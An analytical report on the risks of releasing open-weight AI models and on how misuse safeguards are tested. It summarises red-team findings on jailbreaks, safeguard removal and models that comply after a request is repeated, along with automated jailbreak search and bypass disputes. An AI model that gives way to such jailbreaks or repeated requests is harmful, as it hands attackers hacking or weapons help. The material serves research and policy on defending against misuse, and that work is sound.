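Open-weight models are also often much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28 at advertised prices. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. This competition limits what providers of hosted models can charge.

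People can also adapt an open-weight model to needs that a large company might ignore, such as a language with few speakers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the programming site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The paper concedes that direct evidence of the economic benefit is limited.

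The broadest argument is that if a few companies hold every capable model, they have the power to decide who may use one and for what, and they can read what everyone asks. People can use a downloaded model without applying to a company for permission. Commey points out that a company that earns money from access may withhold more than the public interest requires. A company that profits when its model becomes a standard may instead release too freely, because other people suffer the harm from misuse.

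People get these benefits only if they can run the model. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. A clinic that wanted to use K3 would probably have to rent the chips, and would then depend on an outside company again.

### The case against

Developers cannot recall published weights. Websites that host model files can remove them, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Corrections are just as hard to enforce, because people can keep using the old version. Licenses offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's license forbade.

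Developers also cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model. Someone who spends six months planning an attack with one leaves no record that the developer could examine. Attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the providers of those closed models will not see them doing it.

Anyone with the weights can cheaply train away a model's refusals, and some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has more safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past them in 64%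 to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. AISI, which has no model to sell, similarly found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when testers repeated the request a few times.

### How much danger does one release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people should judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds. An assessor first identifies a specific threat, then asks how serious it already is without open-weight models and how well existing defenses work against it. The assessor next examines the evidence that open-weight models make the threat worse and asks how easily society could defend against the added danger. Finally, the assessor states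 the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Criminals could write fraudulent emails long before chatbots existed, and spam filters work in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message, so an open-weight model may add little risk. The added risk is greater for sexual deepfakes, because open-weight image models let people with no skill make them in private, while hosted services can refuse to. Victims also have few ways to protect themselves. Kapoor and colleagues found that many studies of misuse had not considered some of these factors, which helps explain why the studies reached conflicting conclusions.

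Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had benefited software but expected some future models to be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They wanted developers to pursue the same benefits by other means, such as special access for researchers and auditors, or a wider public say in how companies run their models. This position is compatible with the marginal-risk test, since a very dangerous model with no substitute would fail it. The two papers differ mainly on what developers should do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that openness adds to a harm before anyone restricts it, while Seger and colleagues would hold back a sufficiently capable model until its developer understood the risk.

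One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the order of release. The first developer to publish a dangerous capability adds a great deal of risk, while a second that publishes it a month later adds almost none. Small additions also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Nine releases that each raised the risk by 8% might all look acceptable, yet together they would double it. Assessors could guard against this by also comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

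Substitutes can also be hard to identify. In May 2025 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4, might help people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues report that an open-weight model DeepSeek updated the same month scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, however, so DeepSeek's model may or may not have been a substitute for that purpose. Commey makes a similar point about cybersecurity, where one model might replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion or deploying a fix.

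### Who finds a substitute first?

The marginal risk of a release also differs from one group to another, and Commey has built a mathematical model of this. It covers sophisticated adversaries, who have the means to pursue substitutes, as well as ordinary defenders and opportunists. If a developer withholds a model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, through a leak, a theft, a rival's release or some other route. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one in the next month stays the same however long it has already waited. If λ is the group's rate per year, the probability that it has a substitute by time t is

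1 − e^(−λt).

An immediate release raises that probability to 1. If the capability is worth q to the group, the release therefore adds, on average,

q · e^(−λt)

to what the group would otherwise have had at time t. A group that finds substitutes quickly gains little from a release, because it would probably have had the capability anyway.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries (λ_S) and 0.70 a year for defenders (λ_D), so their average waits are about 12.6 and 17 months. The table shows the position after one year if the capability is worth the same to everyone (q = 1).

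| Group | Rate per year | Chance of already having a substitute | What a release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other source | close to 0 | close to 0% | nearly 1 |

By these numbers, withholding the model hurts defenders more than it hurts the most dangerous attackers. It hurts opportunists the most, as supporters of withholding hope.

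The order of the first two groups depends on the assumptions. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, a release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. The capability may also be worth more to one side. Commey's baseline sets q at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, a release gives adversaries more for about the first seven months and defenders more after that. Someone worried about the next three months could therefore oppose a release that someone planning for the next three years would support, even if they agreed on every number.

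### Why the calculation does not settle the matter

The formula measures how much capability each group gains, but some groups can do far more good or harm than others with the same capability. If each unit lets any attacker do as much harm as it lets a defender prevent, a release adds 0.50 to protection and about 1.39 to harm. For the release to be justified, defenders would have to prevent nearly three times as much harm per unit as attackers do. But if opportunists did only a tenth as much harm per unit as skilled adversaries, protection and harm would be almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49. Nobody has measured how much harm any of these groups would do or prevent per unit.

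A full comparison also has to include the losses that occur because released weights can't be recalled, and benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy and competition. Commey adds these to the model and compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. At the baseline values, the head start narrowly beats open weights with safeguards, and controlled access comes third.

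Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy came out best in some of them.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it came out best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Head start for defenders, then release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey explored, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access did best in 32.3% of cases, and open weights with safeguards in 33.4%. How the results vary with the assumptions is more informative than the totals. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest. It also did better when adversaries were slow to find substitutes. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding the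 weights does not reduce its capabilities, so the case for withholding them depends on stopping other actors.

In the model's baseline, default safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI 13% less useful to defenders. Skilled attackers are assumed to be able to strip out the safeguards, but the safeguards still deter people who lack the skill or don't bother. A developer that publishes weights therefore has reason to include refusals, although one determined person could undo that benefit by sharing a copy without them.

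As Commey says, all these rates and percentages are illustrative assumptions. Nobody has measured several of the most important quantities, including how long a criminal group takes to find an adequate substitute and how many people would attack someone only if a model were free to download. The exercise is useful mainly because anyone arguing for or against a release must say which group they mean and what that group would otherwise do.

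### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can let selected defenders use a model first and publish its weights later. The head start works only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years. The probability that they finish around time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the probability that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole period gives the chance of success,

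P = μ / (μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The table uses Commey's rate of 0.95 for adversaries. The first column of results assumes defenders need three months on average (μ = 4). The second uses Commey's own baseline of nearly five months (μ = 2.5).

| Length of head start | Defenders need 3 months on average | Defenders need nearly 5 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 14% | 9% |
| Three months | 57% | 42% |
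| Six months | 74% | 60% |
| One year | 80% | 70% |

Doubling the head start from three months to six helps a good deal, but doubling it again adds much less. Even an endless head start would succeed only 81% of the time in the first column, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute before defenders have finished. If defenders take an average of two years to finish and adversaries take an average of three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of success.

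In August 2026, Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under a license that permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools.

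On the assumptions in the table, those partners had about a one-in-seven chance of being ready within two weeks. They would have had an even chance if they could find flaws, repair them and deliver the fixes in about 20 days on average. Two weeks was probably enough to test the model and start looking for flaws, but too short to protect many people from what it could do. OpenAI took 264 days to release the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, when there was far less to repair.

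The formula treats all defenders as one, so it doesn't account for how many people each protects. Mozilla can protect nearly every Firefox user with one update, while a water company that repairs its own network protects only its customers. Choosing the right participants may therefore matter as much as the length of the head start. Commey suggests tying public release to milestones instead of a date, such as defenders having tested their patches and covered the most important open-source software. Developers would then have to publish how far the repairs had progressed, which few now do.

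### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers can measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, though they can't observe when a criminal group finds a substitute. AISI measured this lag in July 2026 by giving both kinds of model the same 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

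GLM-5.3 gave a similar result in October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, the research group where Lee and Barry work, also tracks general ability. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag in general ability of four months for the first part of 2026, up from about three months in October 2025.

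| Measurement | What it covered | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

Scores on public tests may make open models' lag behind closed ones look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions.

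In July, AISI did not know whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement in hacking that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought that spring. Open-weight models have since largely matched it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, equaled a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. So open-weight models still lag closed ones by about five months, but the abilities that become freely available have grown much more dangerous.

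The wait in Commey's formula can be shorter or longer than the gap between release dates. A spy agency might steal a model on the day its developer finishes it, and a small charity might wait years for hardware that can run an open one. But the gap does matter for opportunists. The figure of nearly 1 in the earlier table assumes that they find no substitute within a year. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after six months, opportunists have it too, and the first developer's decision affects who has the capability only during those six months.

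A public release of a substitute model also reaches everyone on the same day. Commey's formula leaves this out because it treats each group's wait for a substitute as independent of the others. When substitutes come mostly from public releases, defenders are less likely to fall behind sophisticated adversaries, which weakens the argument that withholding weights mainly hurts defenders. That argument is stronger where adversaries steal models or build their own.

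### What a few months can buy

Fasano and colleagues describe the roughly five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 as a head start for defenders, who used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Repairs were much slower, and each one then had to reach users.

That last step is risky because open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches people's computers, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A few months' lag therefore protects people only if software makers use it to deliver updates faster as well as to find more flaws.

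Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the head start mattered much. In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, with little public evidence of unusual harm. A flood of newly disclosed critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert points out that a working attack on a browser is only one step, since the attacker must still get people to visit a harmful website.

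The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about whether defenders needed a head start in April. By September, selected defenders had spent five months searching important software with a comparable model. Little damage after that could mean that the head start was unnecessary or that it worked. One month is also a short time to notice attacks, because victims often discover break-ins late and don't always report them. Still, the quiet weeks count against predictions of immediate catastrophe, and Lambert is right that public forecasts should be checked this way.

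Delay protects people less where nobody can prepare a defense in a few months. A new vaccine may take years, so a six-month delay before a model can help design a pathogen would mostly postpone the danger. The case for withholding weights in biology therefore depends on keeping the capability scarce for a long time, which one developer cannot do if others publish it. AISI warns that its measurements cover only hacking and do not show how far open-weight models lag in other fields.

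### Releasing a model in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open a model in proportion to how safe they can show it to be. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels wanted to stop one company from withholding a model as dangerous while another freely publishes a similar one. Under their proposal, evaluators would test each model against specific threats before anyone decided on its release.

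Most models would probably remain open to everyone. A model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value could go to researchers with verified credentials. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive records this way. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can use it without obtaining the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe the related measures of releasing a model in stages and giving auditors full access beforehand.

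Verified downloads give researchers most of what they want from open weights, but the downloaded copies can leak, a risk that a sandbox avoids. If 500 researchers each hold a copy, and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. A leaked copy can spread to anyone and, like an open release, can't be recalled. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox with good tools for inspecting the weights is therefore the better choice, even if researchers find it less convenient.

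Özcan and colleagues would give much of the work of setting the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, because formal international standards take too long to write. They want specialists involved throughout, much as a scientific board advises the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. But specialists may disagree. Two expert reports on AI and biological weapons gave very different impressions of the urgency, partly because one focused on protein design tools and the other on language models.

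A model's tier should also change over time. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, strict limits on the original protect fewer people but still burden its honest users. Commey recommends reviewing a release decision when new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply or people start removing a model's safeguards. Reviewers may also find that promised repairs never reached users, which would be a reason to extend a head start.

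Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them". They suggest that developers who care about openness do more to help people use existing open-weight models. That would meet many everyday needs, such as translation or medical notes, but it would do less for a hospital or government defending its network against an attacker with a newer model.

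## How can anyone tell whether a safeguard works?

A safeguard matters to the public if it leads to fewer people being harmed, but almost no test measures that directly. Most tests measure how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, or how hard the safeguards are to get past. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon does no harm even if its safeguards are useless, while a capable model with strong safeguards can still do harm once somebody posts a working jailbreak online.

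| Question | How researchers measure it | What a reassuring answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model give dangerous help with its safeguards off? | Capability tests and uplift trials | Whether the next model could |
| How much effort does it take to get past the safeguards? | Red-teaming and paid bounties | Whether attackers will make that effort or share what they find |
| Does harm in the world fall? | Incident data | Whether the safeguard was the reason |

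### With the safeguards off

In a capability test, researchers give the model a task and score the result, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated network. In an uplift trial, researchers assign some participants to work with a model and others to work without it, then compare how well the participants do.

The two methods can give very different impressions. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

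In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this question. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

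Only 4 of 77 people with the models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without them (6.6%) finished the three central tasks, but the group with models got further through most of the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

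The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners a very large benefit, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Models help beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The group with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed.

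UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has a similar result for planning. People without a scientific background who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. For example, if 20% succeeded with only the internet, about 54% would succeed with a model.

The gap between these results probably exists mostly because a correct answer on a screen completes the task, while in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the instruction. The laboratory evidence is mixed, however. UK AISI also mentions internal studies in which beginners succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the one task where they could test for it.

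Uplift trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still doing their lab work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also excluded trained biologists, who may gain more from a model because they can recognize its mistakes and ask better questions.

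### How much effort it takes to get past them

Red-teamers can report the share of attacks that fail or the time it takes to find one that works. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The time an expert needs to find a working attack is therefore more useful to a developer than the share of attacks that fail.

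UK AISI's red team measures that time. It looks for universal jailbreaks, and by December 2025 it had found one for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The best-defended systems had nevertheless become much harder to break. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique, roughly 40 times the effort.

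That progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, the head of UK AISI's red team said that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The institute found safeguards much easier to break on topics other than biological weapons, partly because some developers had built extra monitoring for biology alone. It also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Safeguards improved when developers spent money and staff time on them.

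The results from 2026 concern hacking more than biology.

| Date | System and topic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Earlier of two leading systems, biological misuse | Broken in 10 minutes |
| Six months later | Later system, biological misuse | Broken in more than 7 hours |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, hacking | Broken in about 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, hacking | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing |

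The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports the May result. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports the June result, which combines the hours spent by UK AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff. The rows therefore don't form a single trend. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours is a much stronger result than finding one in seven hours.

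Attackers have also become more efficient. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program searches for jailbreaks, hours of expert labor become a less reliable measure of how difficult an attack is, so testers should also report how much computing the attack used.

Even an accurate measure of how long experts take to break a safeguard applies only to the first break. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and publishes it, everyone else can copy it in a few minutes. UK AISI expects that a beginner would need far longer than its experts to find a jailbreak, but many beginners could use a published one instead.

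Paid bounties bring in more people to test a safeguard than a developer could hire. Anthropic's contest, for example, had 405 invited participants. A lack of reports is reassuring only if the reward is large enough, because someone who can sell a jailbreak to criminals for more than the developer pays has little reason to report it.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack, because a model may drop its refusal and then give a vague or wrong answer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tried automated attacks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. Using the same judges throughout makes results comparable across models, but it does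 not establish that the answers would have worked. For most weapons questions, judging that would take an expert or a laboratory.

### Whether harm falls

Incident data, such as Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts, come mainly from providers, which count the misuse they catch. These data can show how attackers work, but a change in the number of bans is hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service every year. If the provider catches half of them one year and 80% the next, its bans rise from 500 to 800 although misuse has not changed.

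A provider could learn more by applying a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its accounts and comparing how many victims later trace an attack to each half. This could work for scams, because they are common and their victims complain. Even then, if a gang moved to an open-weight model and kept running scams, the provider would no longer be able to count its victims.

Counting catastrophes can't show whether a safeguard prevents them, because they are too rare. If large attacks happened at random at a steady rate of one a year, about 5% of three-year periods would still pass without one, so three years without an attack is compatible with a rate that high. Smaller differences in risk are even harder to detect. If a safeguard cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of a century without one would rise from 13% to 37%, so even 100 years without a catastrophe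 would be only modest evidence that the safeguard had helped.

For the worst harms, someone therefore has to estimate how much harm a given uplift would cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the original trial's results and one another's answers. Such agreement is useful to a government that has to make a decision, but no outbreak data exist to check the forecasts against.

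### From a red team to a risk threshold

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary hosted model that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The argument covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, but not organized criminals or states.

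The developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that an attacker would need to make. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

The developer accounts for bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend little time attacking the model. It lets the red team continue and adds time to the team's score whenever the system would have banned it. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The calculation counts getting caught only as lost time, so it leaves out the additional harm that an arrest would prevent.

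The developer then estimates how much harm attackers would do with the model and without it. In each case the yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attacker who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model.

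Safeguards enter through p(t). If an attacker makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded model. With safeguards the attacker needs a further E(r) days to get past them, so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The attacker ends up in the same position but gets there later, and may give up first. In a made-up example, the attacker spends another three weeks defeating safeguards for every week of useful help, so a year with the guarded model provides as much useful help as three months with the unguarded one.

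| How long the attacker persists | Share of attackers | Chance of success with no model | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 1.9% | 0.26% |

With 20 attempts a year, the unguarded model would lead to a successful attack about every 2.6 years. Safeguards lengthen that interval to 19 years, compared with 38 years if the model did not exist. Twelve of the 20 attackers give up before the model has improved their chances at all. If each successful attack does $1 billion of damage, the guarded model adds $26 million a year to the expected damage, while the unguarded model would add $354 million.

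The developer compares the result with a threshold it set in advance. If the threshold is $50 million a year, the guarded model passes. But hardly any of the inputs are measurements, and if there are 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the model adds $52 million and fails, even though its safeguards are the same.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | Expert guess |
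| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert guess |
| How long attackers persist | Expert guess |
| Chance of success with no model | Expert guess |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model, and requests a day | Expert judgment, informed by capability tests |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurements, adjusted for bans and extrapolated |
| Acceptable level of risk | The developer's choice |

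Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and recommend cautious estimates. These estimates are multiplied together, so if a developer doubles its figures for the number of attempts, the damage and the average chance of success, the result is eight times as high. The researchers acknowledge that overcautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

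The model is more useful for comparing choices than for producing a single figure. A developer can use it to examine which guess would have to be wrong for the model to fail, or whether faster bans would reduce risk more than a better classifier. Outsiders can also dispute a particular number, which is much harder when a company says only that its safeguards are adequate.

The rest of the safety case covers the period after release, when the red team keeps attacking and the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans, so a response within a month was soon enough. They doubt that the approach would work where a few requests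 can do serious damage within days. It is therefore better suited to risks from novices attempting biology than to risks from agents that can take over a network within hours.

### Why a passed test may not last

Far more people use a model after its release than before. Suppose each person who tries has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A team of 400 testers would have only a 4% chance of finding one. If 100,000 users tried, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

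Testers also aren't allowed to use some methods that attackers use, such as buying stolen identities to open new accounts, so Clymer and colleagues propose that experts estimate how much these methods help. The requests testers try may be unrepresentative too. UK AISI found that some models answered certain dangerous requests without any jailbreak, even in subjects where their safeguards were otherwise strong.

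Claude Fable 5 had passed its tests shortly before a bypass led to its withdrawal. In June 2026, three days after the model's launch, the US imposed export controls. Anthropic says the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the safeguard had failed, but this gave attackers almost nothing new. The dispute was hard to settle partly because a bypass is evidence of how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard, while the danger depends on what the model can do after that.

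Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic had to accept more false alarms in routine programming to achieve it. In August, by contrast, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that Anthropic had adjusted those safeguards to switch users to a weaker model about 85% less often.

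Both changes may have been sensible, but after each one, earlier test results applied to a system that customers no longer used. A developer that changes its safeguards every few weeks needs to repeat at least the most important tests each time and publish which version each result refers to.

### Who may test

The most informative tests need the developer's cooperation. An outsider with an ordinary account can see that a request failed, but not which safeguard stopped it or how close it came to succeeding. OpenAI has given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the institute read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switch off individual safeguards to test the others separately.

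This cooperation is voluntary, so a developer can also withhold it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get Anthropic's newest model before its release in September 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers early versions of its safeguards and changing its defenses based on what they found. The institute can still test a model after release, but by then attackers can already exploit any weakness it finds.

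Independent researchers have less access and face more risk. Testing a safeguard usually breaks the provider's terms of use, and the requests it requires can get a researcher's account banned. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that providers offer a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. This would remove the most immediate threat, action by the provider, but it would not bind a public prosecutor.

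Longpre and colleagues also propose a standard form for reporting flaws, so that a provider can reproduce a problem quickly, and disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw. They want a shared system for sending reports to every affected company, because a jailbreak that works on one provider's model often works on others. Computer security has had similar arrangements for years. In AI, the habit of disclosing flaws is weak even among specialists, as Happe and Cito found in papers on hacking agents.

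Anthropic opened a program in mid-2026 through which researchers can submit possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also drafted a scale for rating them, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, since nobody had agreed on how serious a bypass must be before a company or government should act. Anthropic rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by combining four scores:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
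- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would get a 0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

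The scale sensibly includes marginal risk, but a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores. Outsiders already disagree with Anthropic about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on explosives and other sensitive subjects, and that the company denied this was a jailbreak. An independent body with confidential access to the model's answers could judge such a claim better than either party.

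### How much to publish about a safeguard

Outsiders cannot check a safeguard they know nothing about, but a detailed description also helps people who want to defeat it. Anthropic has published a long list of what Fable 5's hacking classifiers should block and allow. Security staff can use the list to tell whether a request was blocked by mistake or on purpose, and critics can argue that a blocked category should be allowed or an allowed one blocked. Attackers also learn which requests to disguise, though they could have discovered much of that by testing requests themselves. A working jailbreak or a copy of the classifier would help them far more than the list does.

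UK AISI publishes its results but not its methods or the names of the systems it tests. Its comparison of a system that took 10 minutes to break with one that took seven hours identifies neither. Withholding names protects a poorly defended product from a rush of attackers and probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. But a hospital choosing between the two models cannot find out which one an expert broke in 10 minutes, and the developer of the weaker one faces little public pressure to improve it.

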